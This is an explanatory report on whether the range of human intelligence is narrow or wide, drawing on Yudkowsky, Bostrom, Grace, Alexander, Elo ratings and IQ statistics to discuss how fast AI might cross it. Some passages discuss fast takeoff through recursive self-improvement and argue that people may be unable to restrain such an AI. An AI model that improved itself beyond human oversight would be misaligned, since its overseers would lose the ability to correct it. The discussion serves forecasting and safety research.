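# Is the Range of Human Intelligence Narrow or Wide on an Absolute Scale?

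## The claim and what "narrow" can mean

People differ in how well they reason, learn and solve problems, and these differences look enormous in everyday life. Forecasters of artificial intelligence disagree about how large they are on a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and machines. Some think the range from the least to the most capable people is a tiny part of that scale, so an AI that reaches the bottom of the range will pass the top almost at once. Others think the range is wide and that AI will spend years or decades inside it. Others doubt that there is any single scale on which the range could be narrow or wide.

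The dispute goes back to two drawings in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. One drawing, which Yudkowsky attributes to certain academics, shows a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein spaced evenly along a horizontal line. In Yudkowsky's own drawing, all four are close together near the left end, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and the line continues far to the right, past every mind that has ever existed.

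Yudkowsky showed this version in 2006 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that part of the line for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. The two may well have been answering different questions, since Einstein can be far from the village idiot and still have any amount of line beyond him.

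Both drawings also assume that minds can be placed on a line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that even a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs this assumption, because there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis unless minds can be ordered.

In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander used dates to show what the drawings could imply for AI progress. Someone who pictured the evenly spaced line might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's line, the dates for the mouse and the chimp could stay the same, but AI might then match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander chose the years only for illustration, and later in the essay he doubts the narrow view.

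How much warning people get depends on whether the last step takes ten years or a day. While AI is inside the human range, it is good enough to be useful and weak enough for people to catch its mistakes. According to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on an online forum, the width of the range determines how long the world has between AI that affects the economy and AI that could threaten human survival. A long interval gives developers time to build a system, find where it departs from what they intended, and fix the method before the next system arrives. In a short one, a safety method has to keep working on systems far stronger than any its inventors could test. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) concluded that if AI can improve itself fast relative to human experience, plans that rely on people reacting to it and restraining it will probably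 fail in the long run. He also thought that the everyday scale of intelligence hides AI's approach, because an AI that climbs steadily from spider to lizard to mouse looks stuck on a scale that starts at the village idiot.

### Design, performance and effort

A range can only be narrow in some quantity, and the debate mixes several. For example, when Alexander summarises Yudkowsky's argument on Slate Star Codex, he lists evolutionary work, number of neurons, differences in brain structure and performance on tasks, and treats the gap between an average person and Einstein as trivial on all four. But performance is a different kind of measure from the other three, and a small gap in those need not mean a small gap in performance.

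This report distinguishes three quantities. The design distance between two minds is how much the design of one must change to give the other. Yudkowsky writes about this quantity in his essay, calling it "brain-design-distance", and argues that the village idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts. The performance gap between two people or systems is the difference in what they achieve on a task. Development effort is the research, computing power and data needed to raise an AI from one level to another.

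Two people can be very similar in design and still perform very differently, as runners show. Adults have nearly identical bodies, with the same bones, muscles and organs in the same places. Yet according to *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, the fastest people run a 100-metre sprint about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast.

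The gap in speed between a slow runner and a champion doesn't show how hard it is to build a running machine. Suppose the slow runner has a bad knee. A surgeon may be able to restore most of the lost speed in an afternoon, because the rest of a fast body is already there. An engineer whose robot runs at the same slow pace has no such body to repair, and may need decades to match the champion. Grace (2015) makes the equivalent point about minds in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*: the smartest people may have better-built copies of the same design as everyone else, rather than better designs. So a small difference in design between people does not by itself mean that machines will need little development to cover the same range. How much that difference does tell us about the effort needed is one of the main points in dispute.

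The lower end of the range also needs defining. AI Impacts notes that people in a coma fail at almost any cognitive task, so on a literal reading the human range extends to zero and is trivially wide. The interesting comparison is between ordinary weak performers and the best.

### The units people use

Most measurements of the performance gap between people come from mental tests. An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population. Test publishers convert the raw results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. A commenter on tickybob's *How many OOMs of compute span the human range* (2025), a forum post, stresses that publishers deliberately chose this conversion. The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore no evidence that ability itself has that shape.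 An IQ of 130 means that roughly 2 percent of people score higher, but it doesn't show whether the person thinks a little better than average or enormously better.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a worked example of how SDs translate into rank. In a profession of 2 million people whose skill follows a bell curve, the median member ranks 1,000,000th. Someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone two SDs above ranks about 50,000th. The rank is 2,700th at three SDs and 63rd at four, and the best person in the field falls just short of five. Each additional SD therefore divides the rank by a larger factor, from about three for the first SD to more than forty for the fourth.

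IQ tests are of interest beyond the puzzles in them because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarise this tendency with a common factor called g, for general intelligence. They usually give many people a varied set of tests and extract the one dimension that best accounts for the pattern of scores. The introduction to *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* reports that research since 1904 has repeatedly found that this factor accounts for about 40 percent of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, skills particular to each test, and error. The choice of tests does not matter much, since g factors from two different sets correlate highly, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, though the cause of the correlation between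 tests remains unknown. Because g is derived from differences between people, it cannot be used to place a mouse or a chess program on the same scale.

Games offer a measure that people and machines can share. In chess, the Elo rating system assigns each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the score between the players. In its usual form, a player who is rated *d* points higher should take a share of the points equal to

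1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo points predicts a score of about 76 percent, and a lead of 400 about 91 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference in ratings, so a 200-point lead means the same among beginners as among grandmasters. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the world champion at around 2800. Over that gap, the formula predicts that the beginner would score about one point in every 100,000 games. The champion's rating is three and a half times the beginner's, but that ratio has no meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

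The nearest thing to a unit of development effort is effective compute. Compute is the number of calculations that go into training an AI, and effective compute scales that number up to account for better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as last year, and improved methods make each calculation worth three of last year's, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. People in the field count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and thirtyfold is about one and a half of them. The unit leaves things out, since more compute will not always substitute for a missing idea, but it lets forecasters calculate with amounts of effort. AI Impacts chose not to use a formal unit of effort and instead compared the human range with other ranges, such as the one from mouse to human.

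### From effort to calendar time

Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from matching weak human performers to beating the best. It equals the development effort needed to cover that range, divided by the rate at which research supplies it. Suppose the human range at some task spans a factor of 100 in effective compute. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and at that rate the crossing would take two years. If algorithms and budgets stood still and only chips improved, doubling in power every two years, it would take a little over thirteen. A slow crossing in the past might therefore reflect a wide range or slow progress in the field, and we cannot tell which from the dates alone.

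The pace doesn't have to stay constant either. Yudkowsky argues that progress in computer chips has depended on how difficult each improvement was and how fast human engineers worked. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, better chips would make them faster. In his naive version, computing speed doubles in 18 months with human researchers. Researchers running on the new chips make the next doubling in 9 months, and the one after that in 4.5. The intervals add up to 36 months, at which point speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky thinks the direction of the effect is right, though he doesn't offer this as a forecast, since physical limits would prevent infinite speed. If AI became able to do AI research partway across the human range, it could therefore shorten the time needed to cross the rest, however much effort that takes.

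Takeoff is the period after AI crosses the human range, when it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff can follow a slow crossing if AI only begins to speed up research once it is near the level of the best researchers.

### Two claims in one drawing

Yudkowsky's line contains two claims, and people who argue about it often have only one in mind. The room-above claim is that minds far more capable than Einstein are possible. The fast-crossing claim is that the stretch from a weak to a brilliant human is short, so AI will cover it quickly. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* illustrates this view, held by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with the image of an express train passing through a rural station.

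It is easy to confuse the claim that there is room above humans with the claim that the human range is narrow. *Plenty of room above us* first argues that human ability is not a natural plateau, because accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the width of the birth canal limit it. It then says that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is much smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. That may also be true, but it concerns the space below humans, and slow neurons and narrow birth canals are not evidence for it.

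A thought experiment from Slate Star Codex shows that the room-above claim can be true while the fast-crossing claim is false. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Suppose an AI project starts at zero, reaches the chimp after five years and keeps gaining four points a year. It reaches the village idiot after 12.5 years and Einstein after 50, so the crossing takes 37.5 years, three quarters of the total. If the scale extends to 10,000, the human range covers only 1.5 percent of it, and anyone drawing it to scale would have to put the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, as Yudkowsky does, but the AI still needs 37.5 years to get from one to the other.

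The reverse combination is also possible. Physics might cap intelligence a little above Einstein's, and AI might still cross the human range in a week and then stop improving.

So calling the human range "narrow" requires a comparison as well as a quantity. The room-above claim compares the range with what lies beyond it. Crossing time depends on the effort needed within the range and the pace of research, and forecasters' evidence is mostly the effort and time AI needed to reach the bottom. AI Impacts concludes that the range of human performance is large relative to the space below it, and makes no claim about how far the space above extends. A reader could accept that conclusion and still expect machines to become far more intelligent than Einstein.

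## The case for a narrow range

The argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range has five steps. Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay contains the first three and part of the fourth. It compares minds with one another and does not forecast how fast machines will improve. Yudkowsky added more of the argument in 2013, Bostrom brought it to a much wider audience in 2014, and a critic stated the last step most plainly.

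### 1. All humans share one brain plan

Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus, a cerebellum and the other standard parts of a human brain. In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky acknowledges that minor genetic differences may separate the two, and compares these to engine tweaks.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives a biological reason to expect a narrow range. Suppose gene B helps only animals that already carry gene A. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so while A is rare, B usually ends up in animals it doesn't help. B can spread only once A is common, and a gene C that needs both can spread only once both are common. Complicated organs therefore evolve in steps, and each step has to reach most of the species before the next can begin. The variation that remains among living members of a species is a small set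 of recent changes that don't depend on one another. People's brains do differ, in size among other things, but on this reasoning no healthy person has a major piece of mental machinery that everyone else lacks.

### 2. The difference from a chimp is far larger

Yudkowsky writes that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that the two men differ far less in design from each other than either does from a chimp. The brain parts he lists can't establish this, because chimps also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. In his 2013 paper, he says that human brains look like chimp brains scaled up about four times, with almost the same gross anatomy. He attributes most of the difference between the species to better algorithms, which don't show up in a list of parts.

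The layering argument gives better support. Population genetics has a standard approximation for a mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s*. It has a probability of about 2*s* of ever spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. For an advantage of 3 percent among 500,000 individuals, this comes to

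2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations,

and the mutation has only a 6 percent chance of getting that far. By Yudkowsky's count, a few hundred thousand generations lie between us and the chimps. That leaves time for several hundred changes of this size, each building on the one before, and for many more side by side. Any two people alive today share nearly all of those finished layers, while a chimp has none of them.

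This measures how much work evolution did. It doesn't show how much each layer improved thinking, which Yudkowsky admits is hard to quantify.

### 3. The range looks wide because we only deal with people

The first drawing in the essay is a line with two labels, the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky thinks people picture intelligence on this scale because they deal socially only with human minds. The scale is like a clinical thermometer, which covers only a few degrees because those are the ones that matter to a doctor. A patient at 41°C is in real danger, but those few degrees are a small part of the range of temperatures.

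The evenly spaced drawing he argues against comes from an observation by his colleague Carl Shulman about academics who discuss human enhancement. Besides the mouse, chimp, idiot and Einstein, it includes an average human, then a college professor, then a "transhuman", or enhanced human, who still ranks below Einstein.

Yudkowsky uses Hofstadter's objection at the Singularity Summit to explain how people come to draw the line this way. He attributes his disagreement with Hofstadter, one of his childhood heroes, to a cultural gap. Yudkowsky had read about planet-sized computers at twelve, and he put minds from science fiction at the right-hand end of his line. One of them was Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novel that works out the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that this is reasoning from fictional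 evidence, and defends it only as a way of loosening the imagination. The anecdote may therefore explain why someone would put Einstein at the far right, but it is not evidence about where Einstein belongs. A reader who commented on *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested a different gap, which is that Hofstadter deeply respects human intelligence and finds the prospect of machines overtaking it bleak.

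Several readers objected in 2008 that Einstein achieved vastly more than the village idiot. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to compare what produces achievements, and that achievements are a poor guide to it. If two clones of Einstein had the same education up to the age of 23, and one was then locked in an asylum while the other did physics, only the second would be remembered as a genius.

He also asked readers to imagine a virus that kills so many clever people that the whole IQ distribution drops by one SD. The next generation would still have physicists. Some of them would be people who manage a McDonald's in our world, but their teachers would have noticed them early as the bright ones, and they would have grown up thinking of themselves that way. Because society assigns careers by rank, a modest difference in ability can separate a professor from a janitor, so people's jobs exaggerate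 the differences between their minds. The thought experiment shows that the physics departments would fill up again, but not that the new physicists would discover as much as the old ones, which is the point Yudkowsky's critics emphasize most.

### 4. Evolution made the last step quickly, and without aiming at science

Part of this argument comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He writes that humans evolved to chase deer across the savanna, throw spears into them, and then argue cleverly for a larger share of the meat. Most people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though trillions of synapses are firing as they do it. He compares Einstein doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. If evolution produced physicists by accident, the ability to do physics can't be very far from the ability to hunt and argue.

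Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organisation led to a great leap in cognitive ability, and that this happened swiftly on an evolutionary timescale. Yudkowsky had argued the point at more length the year before. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder to find than the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He anticipates the objection that these are only three named fossils and that nobody knows how much cleverer each was than the last. He replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat all seem to change at a steady or rising pace. He adds that if progress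 had become steadily harder, other species should have had time to catch up, and none has.

Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors competed more with their wits, as Yudkowsky accepts. Evolution would then have increased intelligence more in each generation, which would explain some of the speed and make the step from chimp to human larger than the dates suggest.

We could only ever find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution may have been a fluke that looks easy in hindsight. Yudkowsky replies with a result from the economist Robin Hanson, which he explains using lockpickers. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock would normally take longer than that on its own. A few will get lucky and open all five. For those few, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken no longer, on average,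 than one that normally takes ten, and the five successes will be scattered across the whole five hours. By the same reasoning, if a few very improbable steps led to us, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The stretch from *Australopithecus* to us is too short to be one of them.

I think the most awkward objection concerns language. A species that can pass on what it learns will eventually get to the Moon, even if each of its brains is only modestly better than a chimp's. Yudkowsky takes this seriously and answers that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. But that answer only addresses how far intelligence could extend beyond ours. If the Moon landings were mostly due to culture, then the step from an individual chimp to an individual human was smaller than it looks, and the human range is wider relative to that step.

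### 5. A process that reaches the bottom of the range will soon leave the top

The 2008 essay does not claim that AI needs little development effort to get from the village idiot to Einstein. AI Impacts notes that arguments of this kind only "sometimes go further", from claiming that human minds span a narrow range to making this claim about development effort.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper has a version of the step that starts lower on the scale, with *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and under two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, and he sees no reason why the second stage should be harder for engineers than it was for evolution. He compares human intelligence to the icing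 on a cake that chimps already have. If everything gained since *Homo erectus* is that small a part of the whole, the difference between two living people must be very small.

In a footnote he says that if the ninety years really happened, he would infer that the engineers had found a way to match the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything remotely like one, much as chess programs beat people without playing the way people do. The argument is weakest here, because it applies to machines only if a machine that performs like a weak human does so by having most of what a human brain has, and a program could reach the same scores without it.

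Bostrom's first chapter made the step famous by comparing human-level AI to a stop on a railway line, where the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Later in the book he returns to Einstein and the village idiot. According to Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the two men probably differ less from each other than Einstein would from a superintelligence. That is a claim about how much room there is above human intelligence. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, read the Einstein passage as a warning that people may overlook progress in systems that still seem dumb. The participant objected that this shows only how easy progress could be mistaken for difficult progress, and is no reason to think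 that progress will be easy.

Bostrom's other reasons are that, once a program reaches human level, its owners can buy it more computers and it can read the internet faster than any person could. In another comment in the same discussion, someone asks why anyone would have got a program to human level without already doing both.

Grace gave the fullest statement of the last step in 2015, in order to reject it. The argument is that because the slowest and sharpest humans have nearly identical brains, AI will cross the human range almost instantly, without spending years being employable but limited, or proficient but not worth promoting. Grace objects with the example of a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which makes the same point as the runner with the bad knee.

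### How fast "fast" was

Readers who came to the subject recently tend to underestimate how fast people thought AI might advance. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Hanson expected many AI projects to feed a gradual speed-up of the whole economy. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. He thought that system could then quickly develop technology that would take humans decades.

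By 2013 he was less definite. He wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be months or years, or days or seconds. He argued that a timescale of seconds is less implausible than it sounds, because a processor can carry out billions of sequential operations in one second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover each time it fires. He added that some AIs might need centuries, but that these would be irrelevant because a faster project would overtake them.

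Bostrom's book calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks, and slow if it lasts many years or decades. He thought a fast or medium one more likely and did not rule out a slow one. He also worked through a simple model. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and let the rate at which it grows equal the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose outside researchers supply a constant effort *c*, and the system doubles in ability every 18 months. For that to happen the difficulty must fall in proportion as *I* rises, which gives

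d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*.

Now suppose the system becomes good enough to work on itself, and adds its own intelligence to the effort:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

When the AI contributes as much as everyone else, so that *I* = *c*, its next doubling in ability takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Its ability has grown about a thousandfold shortly before 18 months after that point, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

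The model makes no assumption about how far apart the least and most intelligent people are. A self-improving system would pass quickly through a wide human range as easily as a narrow one, provided it began to improve itself near the bottom. Someone could therefore expect a takeoff in weeks without believing that people are nearly alike in intelligence, so not every prediction of a fast takeoff is a prediction about the human range.

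In Alexander's illustration on Slate Star Codex, AI takes ten years to get from a chimp to an average person, then one day to get from the average person to Einstein. By contrast, his *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a gradual scenario in which AI gains two points a year on an invented scale, matching the village idiot in 2050, the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. For the fifty years after AI reached the average person, some people would still be smarter than the machines and could test them, reprogram them and work beside them as equals. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

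### What the argument leaves alone

Differences between people can be important even if the range is narrow. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky writes that some humans probably cannot understand linear algebra at all, however unjust that may be. A student who fails the course and one who invents new mathematics will lead different lives, even if a chimp could not see the difference.

Yudkowsky does play down the difference between Einstein and other brilliant people. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, the next essay in the series, he argues that Einstein would have been just another genius if he had taken the wrong approach, chosen a less important problem or failed to persist for years. One commenter replied that Einstein may have been smart enough to choose the right problem and see the value of persisting, in which case he was not just another genius.

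Yudkowsky's usual example of the top of the human range is the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann's brain was apparently less than twice the average size, but his scientific output was well over twice the average. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, then, a small difference in design should produce a large gap in performance, so proof that the best people achieve a hundred times as much as ordinary people would not refute it. Such proof would be a problem for Alexander's summary, in which he listed performance among the things on which Einstein and the average person barely differ.

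## The case for a wide range

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that all human brains follow one plan, but they start from what people do with those brains, where the differences look huge. AI Impacts, the group run by Katja Grace, set out this view in January 2015 on a web page about the range of human intelligence, which it was still editing in 2023.

### From no ability to world champion

AI Impacts measures the human range by performance on tasks people care about. It argues that this range is large relative to the space below it, partly because people fill that space. Its impression is that some people recognise cats only slightly better than a patient in a coma does, others do a little better than that, and so on up to the top. If instead everyone except coma patients could recognise a cat almost perfectly, the patients would be oddities and the human range would in practice be narrow.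 AI Impacts also has the impression that most tasks have a similar spread, but it gives no data for either impression.

The case also rests on how far the best people are ahead of mediocre ones. The top researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. If a mediocre researcher produces one unit and the best produces ten, the gap between them is nine times the gap between the mediocre researcher and zero. On a scale drawn this way, the mediocre researcher is close to the mouse and Einstein is far from both, which is where Hofstadter thought he belonged. Everyone in a laboratory has already been through years of selection, so the multiple could be larger in the whole population. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how common such multiples are, or how much of them comes from general ability rather than learning or traits like persistence.

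Comparisons with other human traits also offer some support for a wide range. The most accurate painters make pictures that are hard to tell from photographs, while other people's paintings are arguably hard to tell from a monkey's, so human painting ability covers the whole range between the two. Height is a weaker example. AI Impacts notes that people commonly differ in height by a factor of 1.5, but that is small compared with the difference between a mouse and a giraffe.

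### Where are the animals?

In the podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Filan (2021) put the narrow-range argument to Grace and asked how people with such similar brains could differ so much in intelligence. Grace compared people to wheelbarrows that are broken to different degrees, some so badly that they move nothing. If people vary in the same way, because of harmful mutations or other handicaps, everybody falls short of perfect functioning by a different amount, in some cases all the way to zero. In that case the bottom of the range is always at zero, so the range is wider when the design works better at its best.

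Filan was not satisfied, because a wide range should include some animals. Filan would be very surprised to find a fish species better at maths than one of Filan's friends but worse than Filan, or a monkey whose memory fell between those of two people. Grace replied that animals score zero on many of these tasks. Chickens can't learn languages, for example, so on a scale of language ability many species are at zero, and people cover much of the distance from there to the best human speaker.

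Some animals have a little language ability. Filan mentioned African grey parrots and apes that have learned signs, but thought that any developmentally normal adult uses language better than they do. If so, there is a gap between the best ape and the weakest normal adult, and the question is how it compares with the gap between that adult and the best speaker. Neither of them offered a way to measure this. Filan wondered whether people differ little in their ability to learn even if they differ a lot in what they can do.

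Grace also suggested why the first chess and checkers programs already played roughly like human amateurs. A beginner at chess has to understand the rules and know to try to win, and a fish can do neither. The programmers could supply both from the start because they were human. If that is right, a program can play like a human beginner without having anything like a beginner's mind, because its programmers gave it what separates beginners from fish.

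### Is the average player closer to the beginner or the champion?

A member of an online forum argued that the range is wide because, in mathematics, programming, writing, music and many games, the median practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. The forum member added that the median person could not have invented general relativity before 1920 and could not solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Most people couldn't even make a useful contribution to such work, the forum member argued, so in these fields they are effectively level with infants or chimps.

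Another member pointed out that this argument is circular. We think of general relativity as an example because it was at the top of what any human could do. Even if people were almost identical in ability, the hardest thing any of them had ever done would still be beyond nearly all of them. Similarly, if only one athlete in the world can clear a high-jump bar, everyone else fails, even though the runner-up may miss by only a centimetre.

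The author accepted the objection and restated the claim without the extreme examples. In this version, the weakest people can't do any research in pure mathematics, and median people could contribute something, but their contribution would be much closer to nothing than to the work of the best mathematicians. The critic found this reasonable, but suggested that mathematical research may need a minimum level of ability that happens to lie inside the human range, while in many other tasks each bit of extra ability helps about as much as the last. In that case, research would make people look further apart in ability than they are.

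The author had also claimed that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, and the median human was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a very weak human player. Someone else replied with rough Elo ratings of perhaps 0 for a player who moves at random, 1,000 for the median person who plays chess at all, and 2,850 for Carlsen. By these ratings, the upper gap is 1,850 points, less than twice the lower gap of 1,000.

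The author got a much bigger figure by converting the ratings into expected scores. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 1,000 points means scoring about 316 times as much as the opponent, and a lead of 1,850 means about 42,000 times as much, which is about 133 times the first ratio. The arithmetic is correct, but these ratios multiply when two gaps are combined, so they can't be treated as distances along a line, which is what both sides were arguing about. In rating points, the median player is nearer to the random mover than to Carlsen, as the author wanted to show, but the gaps don't differ by orders of magnitude.

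### Is it only practice?

Carlsen has also spent far more time on chess than the median player. Filan asked Grace whether the human range would turn out to be small if everybody tried as hard as the champions. Grace thought the evidence ruled that out for many activities, because they have enthusiasts who never get near the top. This shows that something besides enthusiasm matters, but not how much of the gap would remain if everyone had equal training, which is what matters for the dispute.

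A reader raised the same difficulty under a short post by Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, using an analogy with AI. Developers might train a language model on general text, test it on British history, then train it further on British history and test it again. The second score would be much better because of the special training, even though the two models are equally capable in general. Improving the general model alone might have taken twenty years of AI progress to produce the same gain. Comparing an untrained person with a chess champion also mixes differences in general ability with differences in special training. The reader would rather know how quickly AI crosses the human range when general ability varies and special training stays fixed.

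AI Impacts says that general intelligence may behave differently from single skills because training affects it less. So the gap between a novice and a champion at a single skill may overstate how far apart people are in general intelligence.

### From single skills to a general AI

The critics' main evidence about speed is that programs took decades to go from beating weak players to beating the best, in chess and several other games. Grace argued in the 2015 post that a general AI should cross the human range gradually too. If an AI is a bundle of skills that each cross the human range over a couple of decades, starting at different times, its overall performance won't jump, because at any moment some skills are far ahead and others are still poor. Grace expected general AI to take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher, and saw no clear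 reason why a more general method should improve faster than a narrow one.

The same post also gives a reason why general AI might cross faster, with a calculation that Grace calls very rough. Among people, brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its SD is about 10 percent of the average size. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a brain therefore adds

ln(2) / 0.1 ≈ 7 SDs of brain size,

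and a third of that is about 2 SDs of intelligence. The chess writer Jonathan Levitt guessed that this much intelligence was worth about 300 Elo points. Chess programs at the time gained only 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubled. At that rate, the 2,000 points between a beginner and the world champion take 33 to 67 doublings. At the brain's rate they take about seven.

If a future AI got as much from extra hardware as brains seem to, it could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. But the calculation assumes that larger brains cause higher intelligence, and that the correlation among people of ordinary brain size still holds for a brain twice as large, which nobody has observed.

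### Alexander looks for an explanation

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing when he first heard it, and then read Grace's evidence about games. His Slate Star Codex essay tries to explain how both could be right. He begins with Grace's own explanation, mutational load, and finds it incomplete. Harmful mutations may well be why people differ, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the one between an average person and Einstein.

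He then considers whether people are bad at chess because their brains were built for something else. In the analogy, a girl has a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game, but it manages only a couple of operations per second despite the fast computer. Brains may be in a similar position. They solve hard equations in milliseconds whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people are poor at mental arithmetic, as Yudkowsky also noted. A poor chess player would be using the calculator made of blocks, which a mouse couldn't build at all. A master, who often reports simply seeing patterns on the board, would have found a way to use more of the real computer.

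This explanation implies that people should perform similarly at tasks their brains did evolve for. Alexander rejects it because driving consists of recognising objects and moving around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. Image recognition fits the explanation better. According to Filan, AI Impacts found that programs went from beginner to superhuman in about three years on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify. Grace pointed out in the interview that evolution prepared people for this task and most are good at it. But nobody had measured human performance well, and Grace thought a person's score depended a lot on how bored they got looking at pictures of dogs.

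Another possibility is that AI spends little time at a truly human level because it is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but coped badly with ice or an animal running into the road. For a long time after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could still do some parts of chess better, and a person and a computer working together could beat either alone. Alexander accepts this, but finds it odd that the average of "far above" and "far below" so often falls within the human range.

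Kaj Sotala, commenting on Slate Star Codex, noted that nobody draws a graph of machines slowly approaching the best humans at arithmetic, which was once the job of human "computers", because machines overtook them almost at once. Another reader added that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. A third replied that this explains why AI is near human level on the tasks we compare, but not why it takes decades to get through the human range on any of them.

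That reply is right about each individual task, but selection can still mislead us about how common slow crossings are. Suppose half of all tasks take AI one year to cross and half take forty, and that new crossings begin at a steady rate. At any given date, about 40 of every 41 crossings in progress will be slow, so anyone looking for tasks where people and machines are evenly matched will find almost only slow crossings. The game records therefore show that wide ranges exist, but they are poor evidence that most ranges are wide. In 2015, Grace mentioned some fast crossings, including arithmetic, but considered them particularly easy or narrow problems.

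### Humans as whales

Alexander prefers the explanation that humans are so far above every other animal that even a small relative difference between people is large compared with the animals' whole range. He invented the "Zoological IQ" scale to illustrate this. On it, a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, so Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above a mouse. Because the top is so high, harmful mutations can leave someone far below Einstein but still well above a chimp.

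At four points a year, as in the earlier example, an AI that had matched the average person would take another 25 years to reach Einstein, longer than the 22.5 years it had taken to get from a mouse to the average person.

The long wait depends on assuming that every point is equally hard to gain. If each doubling of the score takes the same time instead, the human range accounts for two of the about 4.3 doublings from mouse to Einstein. That is 46 percent of the total time, compared with 79 percent when points are equal. Alexander's numbers are invented, so we can't use them to decide between the two assumptions.

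Alexander ran into the same problem when he looked for a real measure. The closest he found was the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). He didn't know which comparison was right.

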